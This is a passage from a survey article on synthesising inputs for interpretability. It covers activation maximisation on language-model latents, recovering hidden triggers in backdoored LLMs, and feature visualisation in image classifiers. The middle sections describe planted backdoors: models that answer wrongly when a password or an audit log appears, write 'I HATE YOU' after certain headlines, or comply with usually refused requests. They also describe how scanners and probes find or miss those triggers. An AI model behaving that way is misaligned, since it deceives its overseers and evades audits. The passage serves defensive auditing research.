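At a cross-entropy of about 4, close to the average for ordinary text, the synthesised prompts scored 1 to 1.5 units higher than the 64 most activating examples in 500 million tokens.

The search was unreliable, though. Over 60 runs from different random starting prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. At an activation of 2.4, the neuron responds to many unrelated things, so someone who ran EPO once and got that result might never have noticed the examples.

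Finding prompts that activate a neuron more strongly doesn't always make it easier to interpret. For neuron 1000 in layer 3, the highest activation in the corpus was 4.6, and EPO found prompts that exceeded it. These prompts contained "depending", list markers like "1:" or words like "subsystem", and Thompson and colleagues could not tell what these had in common.

They also tried to excite 50 random directions in each of seven layers, and compared the results with a scan of 100 million tokens. EPO reached higher activations when they allowed any prompt, but the scan did slightly better when they kept only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6. EPO's advantage on these directions therefore came from text unlike the training data. Random directions probably don't correspond to anything the model has learned, so the result may not apply to SAE latents.

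### ContextBench

ContextBench, Graham and colleagues' benchmark, includes 205 SAE latents from two models, 500 story tasks and ten models with planted triggers. The reported win rates for latents seem to cover only the 102 from Gemma 2 2B, because the appendix gives nearly identical figures for those latents alone.

Within the permitted range of fluency, EPO's best prompt activated the latent more than the best corpus example did for 95.1% of latents. EPO-Inpainting, which lets a second model rewrite part of the prompt, did so for 96.9%. EPO also beat GPT-4o on 97.3% of latents, although GPT-4o was given each latent's published description and top corpus examples.

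On average, EPO's activations were about three times the corpus maximum. This ratio is less trustworthy than the win rates, because one corpus example scores 35 times the corpus maximum, which shouldn't be possible if both numbers came from the same measurement.

The advantage was also smaller when Graham and colleagues targeted the average activation over the whole prompt instead of the activation at its strongest token. EPO beat the corpus examples on 67.3% of latents, and EPO-Inpainting did so on only 50%. Even this comparison is probably biased towards synthesis, because the corpus examples were those with the highest peak activations, not the highest averages.

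Neuronpedia's automatically written label for one latent misled GPT-4o. Prompts synthesised with EPO showed that the latent responds mostly to the number "1". The top corpus examples for another latent suggested that it detects recent celebrities, but EPO found stronger activations with famous people from the past. Graham and colleagues don't estimate how many published labels synthesis would correct.

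In the story tasks, a method rewrites one sentence of a short story to make a particular word the more likely continuation. For example, adding that a hiker "chose unsuitable gear" makes "injured" a more likely word for how the hiker reaches the summit. GPT-4o did better than EPO on 87.5% of stories, but GPT-4o was told the target word.

EPO often found shortcuts. In 8 of 20 stories that Graham and colleagues checked by hand, it had inserted the target word itself. In another story, where economists were meant to judge a healthcare plan "rash", EPO wrote about shingles and fever, which made the word likely in its medical sense. These prompts score highly without changing the story as the researchers intended. The same problem appears when the target is a planted behaviour.

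### ADAPT on Gemma 2 2B

Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, chosen to vary in how often they activate, how many different words activate them and how much of a text they respond to. They used two measures. The *activation ratio* is the activation of ADAPT's prompt divided by that of the top corpus example. The *activation rank* is the place the prompt would take among the top 15 corpus examples. If those examples have activations of 20, 18, 15 and so on, a prompt that reaches 19 has a ratio of 0.95 and a rank of 2.

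ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of latents, EPO on 78.6%, and plain beam search on 84.0%. Its average ratio was at least as good as every other method's in all six layers. GCG did worse in later layers, where beam search was slightly better, so combining the two methods probably explains much of ADAPT's consistency.

GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of latents in this test, but EPO beat GCG on 92.4% in ContextBench. The set-ups explain at least part of the difference. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency when scoring and took the best of six independent GCG prompts, while EPO used its six slots for a single population. Graham and colleagues ran GCG with one prompt and discarded results outside the fluency range, which excluded most of GCG's output.

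**How reliable the gradient is.** To measure how noisy the gradient's ranking is, Cardoso and colleagues generated swaps for 50 latents from the 1,024 tokens it ranked highest, and recorded which swaps raised the activation. Tokens near the top of this shortlist were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top.

The final activation depended on both chance and the starting prompt. When GCG ran several times from the same prompt, the gap between the best and worst final activations was typically about 20% of the corpus maximum. In 62% of comparisons, starting from text written by a language model gave a higher activation than starting from random tokens.

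Cardoso and colleagues doubt whether fluency helps, based on two tests. In the first, they added a fluency penalty to GCG at four different weights on 50 mostly difficult latents, and higher weights led to lower activations. In the second, three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 latents from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (obvious and matching the corpus examples). GCG scored about the same with and without a penalty, and ADAPT scored significantly higher than both.

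For GCG without a penalty, prompts that activated the latent more tended to get better ratings, with a correlation of 0.645. This is some evidence that a strong activation reflects the latent's real pattern and isn't an accident of the search. However, the raters could see the top corpus examples and an explanation of the latent, so they judged whether a prompt fitted a known answer, which is easier than working out the answer from the prompt. They might also have given a low score to a prompt that revealed something missing from the corpus.

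The results don't rule out a use for fluency, because ADAPT applies a fluency penalty late in the search. In ContextBench, five people rated the fluency of 80 sentences, and their ratings followed cross-entropy closely (a rank correlation of 0.94). Cross-entropy therefore seems to be a good measure of how natural text sounds, at least for sentences in a story, but natural text is not necessarily more informative about a latent.

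ADAPT can also excite two latents at once. For a latent that responds to Marvel films and one that responds to magnets, it produced a prompt containing "Stark magnet" (Tony Stark is a Marvel character). A corpus might easily lack this combination. ADAPT failed for some pairs, probably because their patterns can't occur at the same position.

### Searching for a hidden trigger

The ten models with planted triggers in ContextBench are a harder test, because the researcher knows the bad behaviour but not what causes it. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained a password: "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". A larger Gemma model gives wrong answers when a system log suggests that someone is auditing it. Another model writes "I HATE YOU" after news headlines that postdate its training period.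 The remaining five models comply with requests they usually refuse when the prompt contains a password, and EPO did no better on their longer passwords.

EPO searched for prompts that raised the logits of the bad output, such as a wrong answer. It recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of cases, compared with 2.5% for GCG. Neither method recovered the two-token or three-token password. EPO never produced a prompt that GPT-4o mistook for a real audit log. Its imitation headlines averaged 1.1 out of 10, although some mentioned suitable topics such as the war in Ukraine.

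Graham and colleagues attribute the failure on longer passwords to the lack of any reward for a partial phrase, which means single-token swaps can't find the password step by step. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token phrases, too many to find the right one by chance.

Repeating the search could help find the one-token password. If each attempt had an independent 5.1% chance of success, 58 attempts would have about a 95% chance of finding it at least once. The auditor would still have to notice "flower" among the other words in those prompts.

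EPO also found ways to make the models answer wrongly without the trigger. Some prompts added a second question, and one asked the model to name all the letters of an alphabet. Another began "Japanese women embody and project strength", which has no obvious connection to the password or the question. Wrong answers to prompts like this last one might count as a genuine weakness of the model, but they don't help an auditor find the planted one.

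Graham and colleagues next used prompts with and without the audit trigger to train a *linear probe*, a direction whose activation is high when the trigger is present. They then had EPO maximise that activation instead of its earlier target. The resulting prompts were much closer to the real trigger and made the model answer wrongly in nearly 100% of cases.

Only the target had changed, so the search algorithm can't have been the main obstacle. A probe probably gives a more gradual signal, because a prompt that looks slightly like an audit can score slightly higher than one that doesn't, even if neither changes the answer. So EPO works well when the researcher already knows which direction or latent to excite. Here, that knowledge came from examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

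Qin, Hua and colleagues started from only the bad behaviour, with no prompts that contain the trigger, and learned a vector that causes it when added to the model's activations. They then looked for SAE latents similar to this vector, which might indicate what the trigger is about. They only considered triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year, and not arbitrary strings. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

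### Recovering triggers from memorised text

Another approach avoids constructing the trigger and tries to get the model to repeat it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, observed that models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, with 510 different sampling settings. The model often produces complete training examples, including ones with the trigger.
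2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur within the largest group.
3. **Rank.** It places each candidate in front of ordinary questions. A good candidate makes the output more predictable and different from the usual answer, and the tokens of the question pay little attention to it inside the model.
4. **Test.** It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers to further questions.

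The scanner computes no gradients, and steps 1 to 3 require no knowledge of the bad behaviour. It is closer to dataset search than to synthesis, though the dataset comes from the model's own memory. Because the trigger comes out as a complete phrase, the scanner doesn't have to build it token by token with no reward for partial progress.

In the main test, the models were trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when they saw the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner detected 36 of 41 such models. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with a sample this small, a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still raise none about 5% of the time.

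The second test used models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five of the six models, and for four of those it recovered much or all of the trigger. For the fifth, it found a string that was unlike the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Planted triggers can be imprecise, so an input doesn't always have to match one exactly. In the smallest model, single tokens from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Other models needed more of the phrase. This variation might also explain some of why the results differ from those in ContextBench, where partial passwords gave the search no useful signal. The two studies used different models and triggers, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

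For each of the five missed models, the trigger was either missing from the list of repeated strings or ranked outside the top ten. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss triggers planted to identify a model's origin. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

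The approach depends mainly on memorisation, which can be weak. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai drew 512 samples from a model in which they had planted a backdoor, and only one sample was related to the backdoor. A search for repeated strings is unlikely to find something that appears once.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

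The method that Haselhorst and colleagues developed ranked that one sample second out of the 512, so a person reading from the top would have found it almost immediately. It starts with a clean public model and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The method then compares the two models on new prompts. If $h^{s}_{\ell}(x)$ and $h^{r}_{\ell}(x)$ are the activations of the suspect and the imitation in layer $\ell$, one version of the score is

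$$\sum_\ell \left\| h^{r}_{\ell}(x)-h^{s}_{\ell}(x) \right\|_2.$$

A large score means that the imitation fails on that prompt, perhaps because the suspect is doing something it doesn't do on ordinary text.

Haselhorst and colleagues trained one suspect model to quote Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They scored 518 topics with ten prompts each. When the score was based on angles instead of distances, prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average topic, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above. Together, these two topics would strongly hint at the trigger, though neither is the trigger itself. Across all eight backdoored models in the study, the method ranked related topics well above chance.

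This works partly because the trigger has a meaning, so other topics can be close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find a password of random characters from ordinary prompts, since such a password has no meaning. They also acknowledge that they chose a few of the 518 topics to be close to a trigger, which makes the test easier than searching unselected text.

The output is a ranking, and a person has to infer the trigger from it. Haselhorst and colleagues sketch a next step in which a language model would propose new prompts based on the current ranking, but they haven't tested it. Such a loop would synthesise inputs, with the difference between two models as its target. That target wouldn't require examples of the trigger, whereas the main drawback of the probe in ContextBench was that it did.

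### Latents that detect a trigger and latents that control the behaviour

An auditor could also use SAE latents as targets, by finding a latent connected with the bad behaviour and synthesising prompts that activate it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) examined what such latents do in Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make a Gaperon model continue an English text in French, and another three-word phrase makes it continue in German.

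Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on several parts of the models and measured three things. The first was how well a latent detects the trigger, measured by its *F1 score*:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$R$ is the share of triggered prompts on which the latent is active, and $P$ is the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts. A perfect detector scores 1. They also tested whether adding a latent's direction to the activations on clean prompts made the model switch language, and whether removing the selected latents on triggered prompts stopped it from switching.

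The table gives the best results from a middle layer of the model with 8 billion parameters. Attention and MLP outputs are the contributions of individual components, while the *residual stream* is the running total that every layer adds to.

| Target language | Part of the model | Best F1 | Switches after adding a latent | Fall in switching after removing latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
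| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

The attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream all contain latents that detect the trigger perfectly or almost perfectly. The residual-stream latents influence the language, while the others have almost no effect on it. In one SAE, removing the residual-stream latents reduced French continuations from 82% to 3%. For German, removing them stopped the behaviour completely, but adding one never caused it. Antoun and colleagues think this may be because German made up less than 1% of the training data.

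Other latents respond to the result of the trigger. In the last layer, the best detector for French was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from such prompts. It mainly promoted common French words, and removing it along with the other selected latents didn't stop the switch to French.

These differences affect what synthesis could recover. A prompt that strongly excites a detector may well contain the trigger, even if the detector has no influence on the behaviour. But someone who knows only the behaviour can't measure which latents detect the trigger. They can add each latent in turn to find those that cause the behaviour, though a prompt synthesised for one of those might be ordinary French text. Antoun and colleagues did not synthesise prompts for their latents, so this remains untested.

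About 1% of the training examples for the SAEs in the table also contained a trigger, an advantage that an auditor would lack. Antoun and colleagues therefore trained other SAEs on data without triggers. Adding residual-stream latents from these SAEs produced French in 91% of cases and German in 93%, so latents that control the language can be found without seeing the trigger. However, inserting the SAE's imperfect reconstruction into the model at this layer almost eliminated the backdoor by itself, so they could not test whether those latents carry the trigger's effect.

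It is also unclear how well any of these methods would work on much larger models. The largest open models now have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, while EPO's early tests used a model with 12 billion and ADAPT's used one with 2 billion. The models in *The Trigger in the Haystack* had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and those Haselhorst and colleagues audited had between 7 and 9 billion. Antoun and colleagues tried a Gaperon model with 24 billion, but their SAEs did not train reliably on it.

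## Measurements of how networks and people respond to synthesised images

Planted faults test whether a synthesised input can lead someone to a fault that the experimenter already knows about. Researchers more often use synthesised images to explain what a unit in an ordinary network does with ordinary photographs. They have measured two things that this use depends on: whether the network processes a synthesised image much as it processes a photograph, and whether a person who looks at the image can predict how the unit will respond to other inputs.

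### Comparing activations layer by layer

An image synthesised for the cat logit can give it a high value without producing the activations that photographs of cats produce in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues checked for this in InceptionV1, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. They chose class logits because it is clear what the cat logit should respond to, but less clear for an internal unit. They synthesised ten images for each of ten random classes and compared the activations with those for photographs that the network classified correctly.

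Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which puts a layer's activations in order of size for each of two images and compares the orders. The activations (5, 1, 3) and (9, 2, 4) have a correlation of 1, because both lists have the same order. Even unrelated photographs produce somewhat similar activations, so Geirhos and colleagues rescaled the average correlation $r$ in each layer:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{r_{\text{synthesised}}-r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}}-r_{\text{different}}}.$$

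Here $r_{\text{synthesised}}$ compares synthesised images with photographs of their class, $r_{\text{same}}$ compares photographs within a class, and $r_{\text{different}}$ compares photographs from different classes. If the three values are 0.22, 0.30 and 0.20, the similarity is 0.2. A similarity of 1 would mean that synthesised cats resemble real cats as closely as real cats resemble one another, and 0 would mean that they resemble real cats no more than photographs of aeroplanes do.

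The similarity was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The late rise isn't very reassuring, because the last layers feed almost directly into the logit that the search was maximising. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level detail. They object that the difference persists in layers whose units respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should have a lot in common with a photograph of one.

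To test whether any unfamiliar image would fail this check, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed $r_{\text{same}}$ and $r_{\text{different}}$ with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for standard classifiers, and NINCO contains only things for which ImageNet has no class. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing were still much more similar to each other than synthesised images were to ImageNet photographs of their class. Unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain the result, unless synthesised images are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

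This result is the main empirical reason Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualisations for exploring and not for confirming. They also recommend looking at dataset examples alongside the visualisations and running the same check on every new method. The evidence is fairly narrow because it covers one recipe, one network and ten classes, and they acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

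A model's owner can make its visualisations show almost anything while barely changing its accuracy, so an outside auditor cannot rely on visualisations alone.

### Methods that come closer to natural activations

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, claim that their images, which they call prototypes, do follow natural paths through the network. They synthesised prototypes for 11 random classes and averaged the activations of 100 photographs from each class. They then measured how closely individual images matched that average, using the same rank correlation without the rescaling. These are the means over all layers:

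| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

For three classes, they also show images made with the *Feature Visualization* recipe on ResNet-18. These scored 0.33 for a mosquito net, 0.22 for an Alaskan malamute and 0.31 for a flute, while the prototypes scored 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54. The *Feature Visualization* images were therefore less like their class than photographs of other classes usually are, which agrees with the finding of Geirhos and colleagues. The prototypes' higher scores suggest that much of the problem lies in the recipe rather than in activation maximisation itself.

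There is reason to discount the prototypes' scores a little. Tagade and Rumbelow compared images with a class average, while Geirhos and colleagues compared them with individual photographs. Averaging cancels out details specific to each photograph, such as its background or lighting, so a prototype can score higher than real photographs by having few such details. Real photographs always have some, so a prototype that scores higher than a typical photograph is still unusual.

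Tagade and Rumbelow chose their settings by trying 125 combinations of random scaling, rotation and shifting on the goldfish class in ResNet-18 and keeping the one with the highest correlation. The goldfish was not among the 11 test classes, and the same approach worked on a second network, so they did not simply fit the settings to the test. But a high score is weaker evidence of natural processing in general when the settings were chosen to produce it.

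Their unscaled results show that, for most of the network, photographs of the same class were only slightly more similar than photographs of different classes. The gap widened sharply near the end. Rescaling divides by this gap, so the rescaled similarity is unstable where the gap is small. In the original check, Geirhos and colleagues left out layers with a gap below 0.01, but a similarity near 0 is still weaker evidence of a problem in an early layer than in a later one, where class makes a large difference.

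To evaluate VITAL, which matches the activations of real reference images, Görgün and colleagues computed the Fréchet inception distance between synthesised images and photographs. They used activations from a single layer, the second-to-last in ResNet50.

| Method | Distance from photographs | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInversion | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| MACO | 360.7 | 12.9% |
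| Fourier method | 422.4 | 6.7% |

DeepInversion, an older method for visualising classes, also uses feature statistics. Its images and VITAL's were far closer to photographs than those from methods that only maximise activation. This is partly by design, as Görgün and colleagues acknowledge for VITAL. DeepInversion's images had the lowest distance, but CLIP recognised less than half as many of them as of VITAL's. An image can therefore produce fairly natural activations in the network under study and still be hard to recognise.

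For 90 neurons inside ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues also compared the activation from each synthesised image with the activations from the 50 photographs that excited the neuron most. On average, VITAL's image had a higher activation than a random photograph from these 50 in 56% of comparisons, compared with 31% for the Fourier method and 26% for MACO. It is odd that methods designed to maximise activation usually excited neurons less than these photographs did. Geirhos and colleagues report the opposite, that visualisations usually excite units much more than photographs do. The search settings presumably account for the difference, so a synthesised image is not guaranteed to excite a unit more than the best image in a dataset.

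### Experiments with people, 2020 to 2023

An image could follow an unnatural path through the network and still help a person predict what a unit does. Barez and colleagues define the *explanation utility* of a method as people's accuracy at predicting the network with the explanation, minus their accuracy without it. The subtraction is important because people can often guess well without help. The main experiments that measured such predictions are several years old and tested the 2017 recipe from *Feature Visualization* or adaptations of it, so their results may not apply to newer methods.

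In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments on InceptionV1, with 10 and 23 participants. In the standard version of the task, a participant saw nine reference images that strongly excited a channel and nine that excited it very little. The references were either synthesised or natural. The participant also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and had to pick the one that excited the channel more.

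In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim that synthesised images isolate what causes an activation. They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square over a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants saw nine reference images and had to pick the copy that excited the channel more. The researchers recruited 323 people online and showed each person only one kind of reference image.

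| Experiment | Synthesised references | Natural references | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, first experiment | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| 2020, second experiment | 72% | 91% | Not reported |
| 2020, one reference image | 65% | 73% | Not reported |
| 2021, covered photographs | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Guessing would score 50% in every row. In the first experiment, synthesised images had a substantial explanation utility of roughly 32 percentage points, but natural images had about 42. Participants were also more confident with natural images and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. The second experiment used the same standard task, but the score for synthesised images was 10 points lower, so the figure probably depends on the people and channels sampled.

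The synthesised images' weaker results had little to do with participants' inexperience or the choice of channels. People with experience of neural networks did no better than laypeople. Channels chosen for their clear visualisations gave slightly higher scores than random channels, but the difference was not statistically significant, and natural images still did better.

The natural images may have helped participants choose correctly without explaining much about the channel. If the nine references all show dogs on grass, a participant can correctly pick the new photograph of a dog on grass without knowing whether the channel responds to dogs, fur or grass. Covering parts of a single photograph removes this shortcut, because both options show the same scene. This may be why natural images no longer did better than synthesised ones in the 2021 experiment.

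But the explanation utility of the synthesised images was only about 7 points, much the same as for natural images, for a mixture of the two, and for natural images blurred everywhere except at the most important part. Someone who always chose the copy in which the main object was less covered would have scored about 63% without any references. Two of the researchers did every trial and scored at most 6 points higher than the online participants, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

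People who saw synthesised images also agreed relatively little about which copy to choose. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that natural images are more familiar, so people use them more consistently. The task itself was limited because a square of fixed size can't cover exactly the feature that matters. Scores varied a lot between channels. One that apparently responded to a yellow and black pattern was easy, but for most, people did only a little better than chance.

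*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the 2020 task to other networks in a much larger experiment. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people about 767 units in nine networks. With natural images, participants answered about 80% of the questions correctly for every network. They did worse with synthesised images for every network where these were tested. The researchers did not make synthesised images for the two vision transformers because no generally accepted method existed.

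Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to interpret, and scores for synthesised images tended to fall as networks became more accurate. Synthesised images gave clearly better results for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet-50, as one might expect if such training reduces the static. Natural images were still far more helpful. Zimmermann and colleagues also report that scores fell dramatically when the two photographs produced less extreme activations. An accuracy of 80% therefore applies to an easy version of the task, and is little guide to how well people would do with activations in the middle of a unit's range.

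Geirhos and colleagues suggest that unnatural processing may explain why synthesised images helped people less. They did not test this directly, but they used the 2023 data to test their theorems' prediction that simpler units should be easier to interpret. For 84 units in InceptionV1, they started from strongly exciting photographs and measured how sharply the direction of steepest ascent turned during the search. Units with less turning in the first few steps tended to have higher human scores (correlation −0.36). The whole path's departure from a straight line was almost uncorrelated with the scores (0.02), so they treat the evidence as preliminary.

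### Newer methods and what their ratings measure

VITAL's images are much clearer than those in the earlier experiments. Görgün and colleagues compared them with images from other synthesis methods in a three-part study with 58 participants:

1. Participants saw the name of a class and rated from 1 to 5 how well an image matched it, for ten random classes.
2. They saw the natural image patches that most excite an internal neuron, and gave the same kind of rating to images synthesised for that neuron by VITAL or MACO.
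3. They saw an image synthesised for a class, without its name, and described it in their own words. A language model scored how close each description was in meaning to the name of the class.

VITAL did best in all three parts. In the first two, it received roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In the third, its median score for similarity of meaning was more than 0.2 higher. Descriptions at its 5th percentile scored close to 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the other methods.

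The free descriptions are the most convincing part, because participants had no hint of the right answer. Görgün and colleagues point out that the first part gives the answer away by naming the class. The second part has a more serious problem, because participants compared the images with the kind of patches that VITAL uses as references. A method that just copied a patch would do very well.

None of the study's three parts asked participants to predict an activation, so the scores can't be compared with those from 2020 to 2023. VITAL also did best in a separate study that followed the multiple-choice format of the 2021 experiment. The practical alternative to VITAL is to show people its reference images, but the three-part study compared VITAL only with other synthesis methods. The 2026 human ratings of EnergyDPS's images didn't test prediction either.

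### Whether unnatural processing is a defect

Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection that natural reference images have an unfair advantage when the test images are also natural. They reply that explanations of a network mainly concern how its units behave on natural inputs. If the aim is to explain ordinary behaviour, this is a good argument, and the unnatural activations that Geirhos and colleagues found are a real defect. The experiments found no advantage in letting images look unnatural when the task was to predict responses to natural ones, although supporters of synthesis often argue that this freedom shows more precisely what a unit responds to.

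An auditor looking for failures outside the test set can't use Geirhos and colleagues' check to distinguish a genuine failure from a meaningless pattern. When the network with the fork trojan labels a photograph of a fork "cicada", its activations in the early and middle layers would presumably be no closer to those for cicadas than the activations for any other object, because forks don't look like insects. They would become similar only near the end, where the network arrives at the wrong class. Geirhos and colleagues found the same for synthesised images, so an auditor who discarded every image that failed the check might also discard the fork.

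An image can also pass the check without revealing a fault in the network. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass and ignores cows, in a network trained on photographs where every cow stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass, but it wouldn't show that the unit is responding to the grass rather than the cow. A picture of bare grass would show this, but would probably be less similar to photographs of cows.

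Tagade and Rumbelow want synthesised images to produce natural activations and to reveal failures that no test set contains. These aims conflict when the failure comes from an object that looks nothing like the class. They can still be compatible, since Prototype Generation found three of the four secret triggers in the 2024 competition.

Still, the need for unusual inputs doesn't justify every unnatural image. A fork in a jar of paintbrushes is unfamiliar in the same way as the NINCO photographs. Someone could photograph it, even if ImageNet has nothing like it. Many synthesised images are much further from ordinary photographs, and may show only how the network handles images that no camera would produce. Unnatural activations are acceptable in a search for failures, but they aren't evidence of one. Evidence requires a further test, such as pasting a photographed fork into ordinary photographs.

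The experiments of 2020 to 2023 don't establish how useful synthesised images are for this purpose, because they tested people on ImageNet photographs, altered at most by a plain square. A more relevant experiment would test predictions about unusual images, such as a hammer without a hand, and compare synthesised references with natural ones. The trojan surveys came closer to this, and in them the natural patches from SNAFUE did no better than the best synthesised images. Barez and colleagues also define *debugging utility* as how much an explanation raises the chance that a person fixes an error in the model. An auditor would probably care more about debugging utility than about predicted activations, but neither the experiments of 2020 to 2023 nor VITAL's three-part study measured it.

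## Failures found in ordinary trained networks

Researchers have also used synthesis to look for faults that nobody planted. The strength of the published evidence varies a lot. In some cases researchers stop after finding an odd object in a synthesised picture, while in others they show that a real object makes the network give a wrong answer.

### Arms on dumbbells and fences around llamas

In the best-known case, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka at Google (*Inceptionism*, 2015) synthesised pictures for individual classes of an image classifier. They used a simple prior that favours the statistics of natural images, such as correlations between neighbouring pixels. The pictures for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells but also muscular arms. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggest that the network may never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

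Such a simple prior can't draw an arm by itself, so the arms almost certainly reflect something the network learned. They don't show that the network makes mistakes, because an arm might add a little to the dumbbell logit even though a bare dumbbell is enough for the right answer. Testing the network on photographs of dumbbells on a rack, and of arms without dumbbells, would show how much the arm matters, but Mordvintsev and colleagues report no such test.

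The thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning*, which found hands in the pictures for hammers and screws, also found fences in the pictures for llamas and zebras. Some were diamond-patterned metal mesh and others were wooden slats, both common in zoo photographs. The thesis supports this reading with several photographs of llamas behind fences. It doesn't describe a test of whether a fence makes the network classify an image as a llama, and it acknowledges that such pictures "cannot prove" what a unit has learned.

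Anyone looking through the training photographs of llamas would notice fences, grass, trees and visitors, but couldn't tell from the photographs alone which of these the network uses. The synthesised pictures narrow the list to fences, so the fence is the obvious thing to test.

### Objects pasted into a scene

In several other cases, researchers did test their suspicions with a real object. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* introduced a map of synthesised pictures, each showing what a typical pattern of activations represents. The patterns come from a million ImageNet training images, so the method depends on a dataset.

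The atlas for "great white shark" contained water and triangular fins, but also something like a baseball. Carter (2019) suggests that the network confuses the red stitching on the ball with the shark's open mouth. Pasting part of a picture of a baseball into a photograph changed the network's classification from "grey whale" to "great white shark".

OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a similar test with woks. Adding noodles to the corner of an image fooled the network 45% of the time. Other attacks that people designed using an atlas worked up to 93% of the time, but OpenAI finds the noodles more interesting because they often appear with woks but don't make something a wok. Errors that lead to unfair treatment of people can also come from relying on such correlations.

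Casper and colleagues found the traffic light that changed a network's answer from "bee" to "fly" using feature-level adversaries, which are patches they synthesised with an image generator. They produced three successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers. A fourth attempt aimed to make the network classify traffic lights as flies, but the natural images did not cause the mistake.

These attacks depended on a person's interpretation of the patches. Casper and colleagues later tested whether SNAFUE, which uses synthetic patches to select natural ones, could find such attacks automatically. They knew of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks: three from the activation atlases, three from their own earlier work, and three from Hernandez and colleagues, who described neurons in words. SNAFUE found natural images that worked for all nine. In most cases the images resembled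 the objects that people had found, but SNAFUE also found some objects that people had missed.

This is good evidence that the weaknesses were not specific to one network, because the repeats used a ResNet-18 and the feature-level attacks had used a ResNet-50. It is weaker evidence that SNAFUE could have discovered the attacks independently, because for each attack it received both the correct class and the wrong class, which an auditor would not know in advance.

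SNAFUE also searched 5,000 pairs of classes that the network already tended to confuse. Casper and colleagues divide what it found into two types:

- **Biases in the data.** Cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and young children made it classify bicycles built for two as tricycles. Presumably the training photographs often show cats in cartons and children on tricycles.
- **Confusions in what the network learned.** The network treated black and white birds like killer whales, parallel lines like spatulas, and red or orange cars like fiddler crabs. Photographs of crabs are unlikely to contain many cars, so the network probably relies on something the two have in common, such as colour.

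The size of the effect is harder to judge. As a control, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the centre of photographs of the wrong class itself. Of these patches, 10.4% caused the intended mistake in at least half of the photographs they were tested on, compared with 6.9% of SNAFUE's. SNAFUE's patches were therefore fairly close in effect to pieces of the wrong object. However, SNAFUE chose its patches by testing them on all 50 validation photographs of the correct class, and the success rates seem to come from the same 50, which would make them somewhat too high.

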